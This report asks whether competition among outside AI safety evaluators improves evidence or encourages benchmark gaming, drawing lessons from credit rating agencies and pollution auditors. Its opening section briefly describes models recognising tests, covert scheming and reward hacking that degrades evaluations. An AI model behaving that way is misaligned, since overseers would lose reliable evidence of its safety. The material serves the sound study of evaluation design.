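# Does competition between independent evaluators improve safety evidence, or increase gaming of benchmarks?

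## What safety evidence is, and four ways to compete over it

A safety evaluation of an AI model is a set of questions, tasks or staged situations that a tester puts to the model, and an analysis of its responses. Some evaluations measure what a model can do, such as hack into a network or help someone build a biological weapon. Others look for unwanted behaviour such as lying, and some examine the company's safety procedures. Companies that build advanced models run these tests in-house and usually report the results in a document called a system card. They increasingly bring in outside testers too. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that in September 2026 executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a voluntary pledge that included working with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

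Whether those outsiders should compete, and for what, is a separate question. Competition might make them look harder for flaws. It might also make them eager to please the company that hires them, or help companies learn to pass the tests. In this report, the developer is the company or group that builds the system under test. An evaluator is a person or organisation outside the developer that tests the system or checks the developer's claims. Safety evidence means the test results, audits and analyses that someone offers to show that a system will not cause a given harm.

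### What evaluators do

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, describes a typical exercise in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026). Its researchers cast a model as an AI research assistant, gave it opportunities to sabotage safety research, and recorded whether it took them. A second model ran the conversation, and could rewind it and try another branch when the model under test refused a task or showed signs of recognising the test.

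According to the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, outside evaluators do three different jobs. They may confirm the developer's own work by rerunning its tests or reviewing its reasoning. They may use their own methods to see whether they reach the same conclusion as the developer. Or they may provide expertise the developer lacks, say in biosecurity, which helps the developer but does little to check its claims. Red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its failures before others do, usually falls under the second job.

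### Why a clean result is only a sample

Suppose a red team sends a model 520 harmful requests, as many as in the widely used public set AdvBench, and the model refuses them all. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that the model would comply with at most 0.57% of such requests, at 95% confidence. But a model that complies with one in a thousand would still refuse all 520 about 59% of the time (0.999^520 ≈ 0.59).

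A tester who wants to keep the chance of such a false all-clear below 5% needs 299 prompts if the true failure rate is one in a hundred, about 3,000 if it is one in a thousand, and about 30,000 if it is one in ten thousand. Kaur treats this as both a defence and a criticism of benchmarks (standard sets of test items). The existing public sets are mostly big enough to detect common failures but orders of magnitude too small for rare and catastrophic ones.

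Even these figures are too optimistic, because they treat every prompt as an independent trial. Test authors tend to write many prompts from a few templates, and a model that refuses one prompt will probably refuse similar ones. If the prompts come in families of 25, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each family, 520 prompts carry roughly as much information as 150 independent ones. Under Kaur's accounting, a hundred attempts by an expert who adapts each one to the model's last answer count as one trial.

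The tester may also not have tried the right method. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) give an example in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory bug, in one benchmark. Other researchers then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% with several. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations establish lower bounds on what a model can do, never upper bounds. Kaur's 0.57% is consistent with this because it limits only how often one fixed procedure would draw out harm, and a better procedure could draw it out more often.

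### Three tests of good evidence

No evaluation amounts to proof, but some are much better than others. Good safety evidence reveals real flaws, predicts behaviour outside the test, and can be checked by others.

Kaur shows that an attack campaign can succeed often and still be poor at catching flaws. If a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, its failure against a model lowers the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If it succeeds against 90% of both, its failure doesn't change those odds. To find out which kind of campaign they are running, evaluators need to try it on a model they know has the flaw, and Kaur notes that developers almost never report the result of such a trial.

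Predicting how a model will behave after release is harder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between results before release and behaviour in the world. In one of its examples, models that researchers had tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Developers can narrow the gap by testing on material closer to real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method in which a tester takes the openings of past conversations, with identifying details removed, has the new model write the next reply, and audits that reply. The method works least well when a model uses tools, because the tester may also have to rebuild the state of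 outside systems.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is under test, can stop test results from predicting how the model behaves in ordinary use. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example. A test finds scheming (covert pursuit of goals the developer does not want) in 5% of runs, and the developer claims that the rate in ordinary use is below 10%. If the test setting suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the rate in ordinary use is 25%. More runs of the same test would only measure the 5% more precisely. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a leading model because the model too often mentioned that it might be under test.

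To check a developer's test by rerunning it, evaluators need access to nearly the same version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that they often cannot get this access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) add in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information.

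A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe, and outsiders can challenge it if they can see it. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), reviewers objected that Google DeepMind's case rested almost entirely on tests of behaviour, with no argument for why such tests could suffice.

But a test can return the same score every time and still miss what it should measure, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks with a team of 29 experts and found widespread weaknesses in how the designers had defined and scored what they claimed to measure, including "safety" and "robustness".

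### Goodhart's law, gaming and real improvement

Charles Goodhart, a British economist, observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once the authorities used them for control. Marilyn Strathern later gave this idea, known as Goodhart's law, its popular form: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) lists three ways this happens with AI benchmarks. Developers train on data that includes the test items, report results selectively, or tune the model to its raters' tastes. In each case the score rises but becomes a less accurate measure of the model's ability.

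Gaming means raising a test result without a matching improvement in what the test is meant to measure. It doesn't require cheating. A developer that trains in good faith on every published example of a failure may end up with a model that has learned only those examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions that researchers got past safety training just by putting harmful requests in the past tense.

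But a test that changes behaviour is often working as intended. If a developer learns of a flaw from a benchmark and repairs it, that should not be called gaming. The way to distinguish repair from gaming is to use a hidden test variant, which is a test item or condition of the same kind as the published ones that the developer has not seen. Suppose a model complies with 20% of harmful requests, both on the published list and on a hidden list of similar ones. After further training, it complies with 1% of the published list. If its compliance on the hidden list also falls to about 1%, the model has improved. If it stays at 20%, the developer has gamed the test, whatever its intentions. A fall to 10% means some of each, which is probably the usual case.

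Hidden variants address the problem of a developer or model focusing its effort on what the test measures. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) describes a worse possibility, in which a capable system weakens the evaluation by producing outputs that evaluators find harder to judge. Adding more test items might not help, since the system could degrade the evaluation faster than people improve it. This argument is so far a conjecture without a proof.

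### Four kinds of competition

Evaluators compete for clients when they seek to be hired by the party they judge, as audit firms do when they bid for a developer's contract. They compete for findings when someone rewards them for each flaw they discover and confirm. The simplest form is a cash bounty for every working attack on a chatbot. Independent groups compete on proposals when they submit rival designs, tests or fixes and a judge compares them under common rules, as cryptographers have done to choose encryption standards. Developers compete for scores when they try to get the best result on a shared test, such as a public leaderboard of language models.

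An argument for competition that works for bounties can fail for audit contracts, because bounty hunters earn money by finding flaws, while auditors who find them may lose the next contract. Four questions help identify such differences: who chooses and pays the evaluator, what earns the reward, what stays hidden, and whether anyone can check the verdict.

Developers have a harder time gaming test items they cannot see, but when findings are withheld, the public has no protection against a flattering selection of them. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) shows that whether rival sources of information expose each other's omissions depends on the cost of withholding evidence. In the paper's mathematical model, each interested party may hold a piece of evidence that it can reveal or withhold but cannot falsify, and it reveals only evidence that is favourable enough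 to its side. If neither revealing nor withholding has a cost, adding a second party does not change the first one's behaviour.

Suppose instead that withholding evidence is risky because an auditor or whistleblower may expose it. A party that is nearly indifferent between disclosing and withholding will then withhold only if silence leaves the decision maker with a more favourable view than the evidence supports. A rival's evidence tends to move that view closer to the truth, so each party gains less from silence and both reveal more. The effect reverses when disclosure is the burden, through legal work or lost trade secrets. Silence then leaves the decision maker with too harsh a view, and a party has less reason to take on the burden of disclosure if its rival's evidence can be expected to soften that view anyway. The decision maker can end up worse off with two sources than with one,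 even if the two have opposite interests.

### Five evaluators and one flaw

A small calculation shows how much the publication rule matters. Suppose a model has one serious flaw, and five evaluators work independently, each with a 30% chance of finding it and no false alarms. The probability that all five miss it is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If all of them publish, the public has about an 83% chance of learning of the flaw.

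If the developer commissions all five evaluators and publishes only the most favourable report, the flaw becomes public only if every evaluator finds it, because the developer can publish any report that misses it. The probability that all five find it is 0.3⁵, about 0.2%.

| Number of evaluators | Flaw becomes public if all reports appear | Flaw becomes public if only the most favourable report appears |
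|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 9% |
| 3 | 66% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 83% | 0.2% |

When the developer chooses which report to publish, each additional evaluator makes the published evidence weaker. If a reader starts out thinking the flaw is as likely as not, five published clean reports should lower that probability to about 14%. One clean report that the developer picked from five should lower it only to 49.9%, so the reader learns almost nothing. This happens because the developer chooses after seeing the results. A developer that had to pick one of five equally good evaluators beforehand, and publish the result, would expose the flaw 30% of the time. In practice, evaluators differ, and a developer may know in advance which ones are lenient. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to prevent developers from choosing evaluators on that basis.

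The 83% figure assumes that the evaluators are independent, which is a strong assumption. If all five use the same tools and test sets, they will tend to find and miss the same flaws. In the extreme case, they all succeed or all fail together, and the chance of discovery is 30%, the same as for one evaluator. If they behave as a single evaluator four times in five and independently otherwise, the chance is about 41%. Using several public test sets may not help much, because Kaur found that AdvBench and HarmBench, another common set, draw on a narrow and partly overlapping range of prompts.

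Nobody seems to have measured this overlap for evaluation organisations, but researchers have measured it for AI models acting as judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models judged the same items, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula divides the number of judges, n, by 1 + (n − 1) times that correlation, which gives the panel the weight of 2.18 independent judges. Five such judges would count for about two independent ones. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 items, about 5% of the total. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

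The evidence is mixed on whether picking judges from different companies helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports substantially more overlap between models from the same developer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that, in its comparisons, judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. The Frontier Model Forum emphasizes method, saying that agreement strengthens confidence when independent parties reach it in different ways.

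Even the average correlation doesn't show how often all the evaluators miss a flaw at once, which is the number that matters most for safety. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a proof by Chen (2026) that correlations between pairs of models are not enough to determine how often a whole pool is wrong together. For human evaluators, the direct way to measure this would be to plant known flaws in test models and count how many get past all five evaluators.

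## Credit ratings after a third agency entered the market

Credit rating agencies compete for clients because the companies and governments that sell bonds, known as issuers, choose which agencies to hire and pay them to rate their debt. The industry is useful for studying this kind of competition because researchers can check the ratings against which borrowers failed to repay over the next few years.

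A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to default. Ratings run from AAA down to D, and each step, such as from A− to A, is called a notch. Bonds rated BBB− or higher are investment grade, and the rest are speculative grade, or junk. Many pension funds can hold only investment-grade bonds, and insurers must hold more capital against bonds with low ratings. Since a higher rating makes borrowing cheaper, issuers gain more from a flattering rating than from an accurate one.

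### How Fitch grew

Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) historically dominated the credit rating business. They used to sell ratings manuals to investors, but switched to charging issuers in the 1970s, according to *Do Credit Rating Agencies Inflate Their Ratings?* (Bae, Driss and Roberts, 2017), a review of the research. Photocopiers let investors share the manuals without buying them, and after the Penn Central railroad went bankrupt in 1970, issuers wanted agencies to vouch for their debt.

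*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) reports that in 2008 S&P's price for rating most corporate issues was up to 0.0425% of their value, with a minimum of $67,500. S&P could therefore earn about $212,000 from rating a $500 million bond.

The study focuses on the rise of Fitch, an old but much smaller agency. New managers recapitalised Fitch in 1989, and it then grew, partly through a merger in 1997 and two acquisitions in 2000. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Most policy makers expected more competition to improve ratings.

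Fitch grew much faster in some industries than in others, which let Becker and Milbourn test that expectation. Its share of real-estate ratings averaged 17% in 1995–2000 and 42% in 2001–2006. Its share in air, water, truck and pipeline transport rose only from 12% to 15%. If competition from Fitch changed how S&P and Moody's behaved, their ratings should have changed more in real estate than in transport. Comparing industries in this way controlled for anything that affected all industries at once and for lasting differences between industries.

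### What happened to the ratings

Ratings from S&P and Moody's rose where Fitch gained market share. A 14-percentage-point increase in Fitch's share was associated with a one-notch upgrade for about one firm in five. When Becker and Milbourn compared each firm with itself over time and controlled for its finances, the estimate fell to one firm in nine and was only weakly statistically significant. The effect was larger for heavily indebted firms, which have the most to gain from a good rating.

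Ratings became less informative as well as higher. Higher ratings alone might do little harm if every investor knew that an A now meant what an A− used to mean. The loss of information showed in bond yields. Investors demand higher yields on riskier bonds, so better ratings should go with lower yields, but this link was about a third weaker in industries at the 75th percentile of Fitch's market share than in those at the 25th.

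The ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one specification, speculative-grade firms were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade firms to default within three years where Fitch had 13% of the ratings, but only 2.2 times as likely where it had 31%. If ratings carried no information, the ratio would be 1.

Those two numbers alone call for caution because the specification has no controls. Fitch's share rose over time, so the low-share cases come mostly from earlier years, and the difference may partly reflect the state of the economy. The sample also has fewer than 200 defaults, only 40 of them by investment-grade firms. With controls for year, industry and firms' finances, ratings still lost almost two-thirds of their power to predict default between the same two levels of competition.

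### When honesty pays

Becker and Milbourn think the likeliest explanation is that competition made a good reputation less valuable. An agency that flatters a client gains business now and risks losing business later, if investors find out. The argument fits in one inequality. An agency stays honest as long as

p × V > g

where p is the chance that an inflated rating will come to light, V is the future profit the agency would then lose, and g is what it gains now by inflating. The table works through this with invented numbers.

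| Situation | p | V | p × V | g | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the entrant | 20% | $60m | $12m | $10m | Honest |
| Entrant cuts future profits by a third | 20% | $40m | $8m | $10m | Inflates |
| Entrant cuts future profits and the gain from inflating by a third | 20% | $40m | $8m | $6.7m | Honest |

The agency in the second row is as greedy as before but has less to lose. Slow feedback makes the problem worse for bonds, since many get their first rating ten or even twenty years before they mature. If an inflated rating is exposed ten years later and the agency discounts future money at 7% a year, the expected loss of $12 million in the first row is worth only about $6 million today, and the agency would inflate the rating even without a new rival.

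The third row shows the weak point in the argument. Competition lowers fees, which also reduces what an agency gains by pleasing a client. Agencies become less honest only if their future profits fall by more than the gain from inflating ratings does. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?* (Vu, Alsakka and ap Gwilym, 2021) mentions an experiment by Rabanal and Rud in which competition reduced the incentive to inflate ratings, partly for this reason.

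A rival can also make the threat of exposure more serious. If clients have nowhere else to go, a disgraced agency keeps most of its business, so V is small even though its profits are large. Becker and Milbourn allow for this and conclude that reputation seems to work best with a modest amount of competition.

### Shopping for the best rating

Published ratings can rise even if every agency stays honest. In ratings shopping, an issuer gets opinions from several agencies and publishes the most favourable. Suppose each agency is equally likely to rate a bond one notch too high, exactly right, or one notch too low. A single agency is right on average, but the best of two ratings is 0.44 notches too high on average, and the best of three is 0.67. The same kind of selection helps a developer that picks one clean report out of five.

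Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), whose work Bae and colleagues summarise, argue that issuers gain more from shopping for ratings when assets are complex, because agencies then disagree more. In the model of Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012), the harm from shopping depends on how many investors take ratings at face value, and a market with two agencies can work less well than a market with one.

A rule requiring issuers to publish every rating they commission would stop ratings shopping, but it would do little about ratings inflation, because the agencies would have raised their ratings before publication.

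Ratings shopping probably doesn't explain what happened after Fitch's entry. S&P and Moody's rate essentially all corporate bonds sold publicly in the United States, and publish their ratings even if the issuer refuses to pay. An issuer could therefore add a high rating from Fitch but couldn't remove a low one from S&P. Becker and Milbourn also measured only the two older agencies' ratings.

Issuers had more freedom to choose their rating agency for structured products, which are securities built from pools of mortgages or other loans. Agencies had too little public data to rate these without the issuer's help. In 2010, the investment firm Redwood Trust approached S&P and Moody's about a mortgage bond. S&P had reservations, so Redwood chose Moody's and sold more than $200 million of bonds with a AAA rating.

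But agencies seem to have inflated ratings in this market too. Griffin and Tang (2012), which Bae and colleagues also review, examined collateralised debt obligations, a complex type of structured product. They found that one major agency often adjusted its ratings upwards, and that the share of each deal it rated AAA correlated at only 0.49 with the share its own risk model supported.

### Did Fitch cause the decline?

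Fitch didn't enter industries at random, so something else might explain both its growth and the higher ratings. Becker and Milbourn tested several possibilities:

- Fitch might have grown fastest in booming industries. Its share had no clear relation to borrowing, profits or the number of ratings issued.
- It might have attracted the safest borrowers. In fact, the bonds it rated tended to have lower ratings from S&P and Moody's than other bonds in the same industry.
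- It might have done best where default was hard to predict. But financial ratios from companies' accounts predicted default about as well where Fitch was strong as where it was weak.

They also replaced Fitch's actual share with one projected from its 1995 position, which later events could not have influenced. The estimated effect on ratings grew, though they warn against reading much into its size.

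Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings once they controlled for unobserved features of industries. This seriously challenges the claim that competition inflated ratings. Becker and Milbourn's tests rule out the most obvious alternative explanations, but their industry controls account only for what stays constant over the period. A change within an industry could still have raised both its ratings and Fitch's share.

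Evidence from other markets tends to support Becker and Milbourn, with exceptions. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Rating Agencies' Market Power Affects Credit Rating Standards* (2022) describes a study of 26 countries from 1994 to 2019, in which S&P and Moody's gave stricter corporate ratings where they had a larger market share. In Canada, Bae and other co-authors found that DBRS, a smaller local agency, gave more favourable ratings when it faced stronger competition from the big American agencies. A small agency may have too little future profit at stake to protect its reputation by rating strictly.

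In the insurance market, by contrast, S&P set a higher standard for an equivalent rating when it began to compete with A.M. Best, until then the only agency. Insurers that were better than others with the same A.M. Best rating sought a second rating from S&P. A strict entrant can evidently find clients among companies that want to stand out from weaker ones with the same rating.

Vu and colleagues studied the ratings of 132 governments between 2000 and 2016 and found that Moody's and S&P's ratings rose when one competitor gained market share and fell when another did. When Fitch's share of a region's ratings rose by about 6 percentage points, Moody's ratings rose the next year by 1.6 notches on average and S&P's by about one. When DBRS's share rose by about 4.5 points, Moody's ratings fell by half a notch and S&P's by 0.3. Vu and colleagues suggest that Moody's and S&P saw Fitch as a serious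 rival for clients, but responded to DBRS, which was relatively lenient, by protecting their own reputation for strictness.

The Fitch effect is suspiciously large. It is several times the effect on corporate ratings, though the change in market share was less than half as large, so it may reflect something else that changed in each region. Vu and colleagues also measure quality mainly by the level of ratings, which doesn't show whether the higher ratings were wrong. Two of their other results do fit the reputation argument. The link between competition and ratings weakened after the United States tightened its regulation of agencies in 2010, and also during recessions, when defaults are more common and an inflated rating is more likely to embarrass the agency that gave it.

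### Does it matter who pays?

In 1974, S&P began charging corporate issuers for ratings, as Moody's already did, which changed who paid S&P but not the number of agencies. Bae, Driss and Roberts report that Jiang and colleagues (2012) found S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before the switch and similar afterwards. S&P's ratings rose most for weaker bonds and for large, frequent issuers, where clients had the most to gain and the most fees to offer.

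Egan-Jones, a small American agency, charged investors rather than issuers. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating agencies?*, compared S&P's ratings of each firm before and after Egan-Jones began to cover it. S&P's ratings became more responsive to credit risk, and its rating changes became more informative.

Under the inequality, Egan-Jones might have had a better effect than Fitch because it did not compete for issuers' fees, so it took little of S&P's future profit. It also gave investors a second opinion to compare with S&P's, which made an inflated rating easier to spot. In the earlier example, raising the chance of exposure from 20% to 30% would increase S&P's expected loss from $12 million to $18 million. Another possible explanation is that Egan-Jones started covering firms when their credit risk was already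 drawing attention, and that S&P would have examined them more closely anyway.

Investors also have reasons to want flattering ratings. An insurer that holds a risky, high-yield bond needs less capital if the bond has a good rating. *Conflict of Interest in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2022) reports that Egan-Jones rated bonds with higher yields more favourably, especially the kinds of bonds insurers usually buy. In 2013 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, sanctioned Egan-Jones for claiming not to know which securities its subscribers held. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) reports that the agency's staff knew some clients' holdings, and sometimes whether a client stood to gain from a rise or a fall in the price.

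Neither issuer-paid nor investor-paid ratings were clearly better in a direct comparison. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, found that S&P's corporate ratings were stricter and more accurate than those of Egan-Jones, which is paid by investors. Fitch's ratings were less strict than Egan-Jones's and no more accurate. S&P and Fitch both charge issuers, so the payment method can't explain the difference between them.

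Investor payment is also hard to sustain. *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies* (Bongaerts, 2019) presents a mathematical model in which agencies paid by investors produce more accurate ratings but cannot take over the market, partly because other investors benefit without paying. Photocopiers had similarly let investors use the old rating manuals without buying them.

The payer's interests seem to matter more than the number of agencies. Fitch, DBRS and Egan-Jones each added a competitor, but the older agencies responded differently to each. However, agencies take a company's confidential information into account only when the company pays them, so ratings would lose that information if issuers stopped paying. AI evaluators similarly depend on developers for access, which gives developers leverage over the evaluators they choose. An alternative is to let the company keep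 paying and supplying information but have someone else choose the evaluator, such as a regulator that assigns auditors at random.

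## Pollution inspectors in New York and Gujarat

New York State licenses private garages to test car emissions and lets drivers choose among them, so the garages compete for clients, as rating agencies do. Investors may desert a rating agency whose ratings prove worthless, but the people who breathe the exhaust don't choose the garage, and a reputation for leniency attracts drivers. In the reputation inequality from the credit-rating case, a lenient garage therefore loses future profits only if the state catches it.

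In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) examined 28,001,355 tests that 11,423 licensed facilities carried out between 2007 and 2010. They wanted to know whether facilities with more rivals nearby passed more cars and, if so, whether the cause was leniency or cleaner cars.

### What a garage gains by passing a car

The state fixes the price of a test, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't win drivers by charging less. Most garages also repair cars, which is far more profitable than testing them. Servicing and repairs for a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee cost over $2,200 a year, and about half of what garages charge for this work is gross profit. Drivers whose car failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year. Failing a car can bring in some repair work immediately, but the driver may have the car retested elsewhere,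 and can get a one-year exemption after spending $450 on repairs.

The test reads the car's onboard computer, which stores a fault code when it detects a problem that could raise emissions. A mechanic can cheat by erasing the codes beforehand. Erasing them also resets several "readiness indicators", which show whether the computer has had time to look for faults and are set again only after substantial driving. New York allows two unset indicators on cars from model years 1996 to 2000 but only one on newer cars. In a University of California study, half of the failing cars whose codes the researchers had cleared could pass under the two-indicator rule. Allowing only one unset indicator halved the opportunity for fraud.

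### Lenient garages or cleaner cars?

Bennett and colleagues counted each garage's rivals within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks. The average garage had 1.6 rivals. Each additional rival was associated with a pass rate 0.07 percentage points higher.

Areas with more competing inspectors might also have newer or better-kept cars, so Bennett and colleagues controlled for make and model, age, mileage, year of test and neighbourhood. The estimate rose slightly, to 0.089 percentage points for each additional rival. Since only 7% of cars fail on average, each additional rival turned roughly one failure in 80 into a pass.

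They then checked whether the effect was larger where leniency would be easier or more profitable. The table gives the change in the pass rate for each additional rival.

| Tests included | Change per additional rival, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All tests | +0.089 |
| Cars from model year 2000 or earlier | +0.254 |
| Cars from model year 2001 or later | about 0 |
| Ordinary cars | +0.107 |
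| Luxury cars | about 0 |
| Established garages | +0.073 |
| Garages in their first year | +0.293 |

Competition raised pass rates only for older cars, whose test was easier to fake. Older cars made up about a third of tests, and a third of their 0.254 effect is close to the overall effect. So competition for clients may do little harm if the test leaves the evaluator little room to cheat. However, older cars also fail more often, so their owners have more use for a lenient garage regardless of the rule on indicators.

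Luxury-car owners were less likely to switch garages, which gave garages less reason to please them. Another comparison used 442 facilities that belong to city governments, universities and utilities and test only their own fleets. These facilities have no customers to lose, and their pass rates fell by about 0.8 points for each additional garage nearby. If only competition mattered, their pass rates would not have changed, so something else about fleets in areas with more garages must also affect their results.

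New garages reacted to rivals about four times as strongly as established ones. They have few loyal customers and can't offer an introductory price, and 40% closed within a year. But with no rivals nearby, a new garage's pass rate was almost a percentage point lower than an established one's. On these estimates, new garages were more lenient than established ones only when they had at least five rivals, and only about 6% of garages had that many.

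The first rival had about three times the average effect on pass rates. Pass rates kept rising up to the sixth rival, though the estimates are statistically reliable only up to the fifth. In some markets where firms compete on price, however, new firms after the third to fifth make almost no difference. Rivals also seem to have reduced the share of very strict garages. Among garages without a nearby rival, 10.9% were in the strictest tenth in the state, compared with 9.1% of those with at least one.

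Bennett and colleagues estimate that at least 39,000 more tests would have ended in failure if no garage had a rival within 0.2 miles. That is only about 2% of the roughly two million failures in the period. The estimate probably understates the effect of competition, because a garage with no rival within that distance may still have several a short drive away. The extra pollution may also be disproportionate to the number of cars, since the worst 1% of cars produce about 20% of all car emissions.

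Bennett and colleagues don't claim to have proved that competition caused the leniency, because garages choose where to open. Still, any other explanation would have to account for why the effect disappears for newer cars, luxury cars and fleets.

### An audit that cost less than the measurements

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, had a similar problem with factories. Since 1996, a court order has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant originally hired and paid its own auditor. An audit team visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sent its report to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

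The scheme had the usual professional safeguards, but none of them seems to have worked. Auditors needed relevant degrees and new certification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $510) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently inventing readings. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a companion report for the study's funder, adds that many of the auditors with the best reputations had cut back or closed their auditing business because they couldn't produce accurate reports at a profit.

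### Four changes to the audit

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. Their sample was all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to use private auditors. They chose 233 of these at random to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 continued to hire their own auditors. The new rules had four parts:

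1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which the researchers had raised for the study. This was enough to cover the average cost of the work and leave a small profit.
3. Each reading had a 20% chance of a backcheck, a second, unannounced measurement. Staff from engineering colleges returned to the plant, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
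4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Even a 20% chance of a backcheck can deter auditors from falsifying many readings. If each reading independently has that chance of being measured again, an auditor who falsifies one has an 80% chance of escaping a backcheck. For an auditor who falsifies ten, the chance that none is backchecked is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Repeated checks are also fairer to honest auditors, because pollution varies from day to day and a single mismatch proves little.

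The accuracy score averaged the differences between the auditor's readings and the backchecks across pollutants, counting overstatements as positive and understatements as negative. An auditor who reported one pollutant too high and another too low could therefore get a perfect score.

### What the backchecks revealed

Duflo and colleagues also backchecked a sample of the plants that still hired their own auditors, to see how the old system performed. The auditors reported that 7% of readings for particulate matter, the dust and soot in chimney gases, exceeded the legal limit, compared with 59% in the backchecks. Auditors put 73% of their readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% in the backchecks. For all pollutants together, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

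The cluster of readings just under the limit looks more like numbers that someone made up to avoid attention than accurate readings from plants that had temporarily cut their emissions. Plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters for the day, much as Volkswagen's cars ran cleaner under test, and this might explain some of the gap without any dishonesty by the auditors. But plants that did this should have produced a wide spread of low readings, and the auditors reported fewer very low particulate readings than the backchecks found.

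Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, but auditors still reported 39% of particulate readings as just under the limit, compared with 14% in the backchecks.

### The same auditor under two sets of rules

More accurate reports might only show that the new scheme attracted more honest auditors. Random assignment of plants doesn't rule this out, because audit firms volunteered for the scheme. This explanation can be tested, because in the second year 15 of the 34 audit firms had some plants in the new scheme and others that had hired them directly.

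Duflo and colleagues found that the same audit firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the new scheme than at other plants. The regulator had tried to ensure honest audits through qualifications and licensing, but the same qualified firm reported differently depending on who had chosen it and whether anyone would check its readings. Higher income alone is unlikely to explain the greater honesty, since firms could have used the extra money for their work at all plants.

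The evidence is weaker when the comparison accounts for each plant's true pollution. The gap between audits and backchecks still shrank within the same firm, but a change that large would occur by chance about one time in eight.

### Cleaner plants

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the group with the new audits, mostly because of lower water pollution. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials of policies, puts the reduction at 28%.

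Almost all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Duflo and colleagues explain this by how the regulator punishes violations, which gave plants slightly over the limit little reason to fear an honest auditor. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its utilities over 70% of the time. For readings up to one and a half times the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time.

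The average fall in pollution depends heavily on a few very dirty plants. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, it shrank by almost half, to 0.11 standard deviations. They think the extreme readings were genuine, because the same plants had long records of violations.

A separate part of the project raised the number of government inspections at some plants from two a year to four. Inspectors cited these plants for more violations, but in preliminary results the estimated fall in pollution, about 0.1 standard deviations, was not statistically significant. These results don't establish that better audits reduce pollution more than extra inspections do.

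### Which change did the work?

Every plant in the new scheme got all four changes, so the experiment can't show which of them made auditors more honest. Duflo and colleagues thought that their sample was too small to test the changes separately, and that some would fail alone. With a higher fee but no backchecks, an auditor could skip the measurements and keep the money. Backchecks would have less effect if plants still chose their auditors, since auditors known for leniency would continue to win business. Random assignment would not help much if the fee didn't cover the cost of an honest audit.

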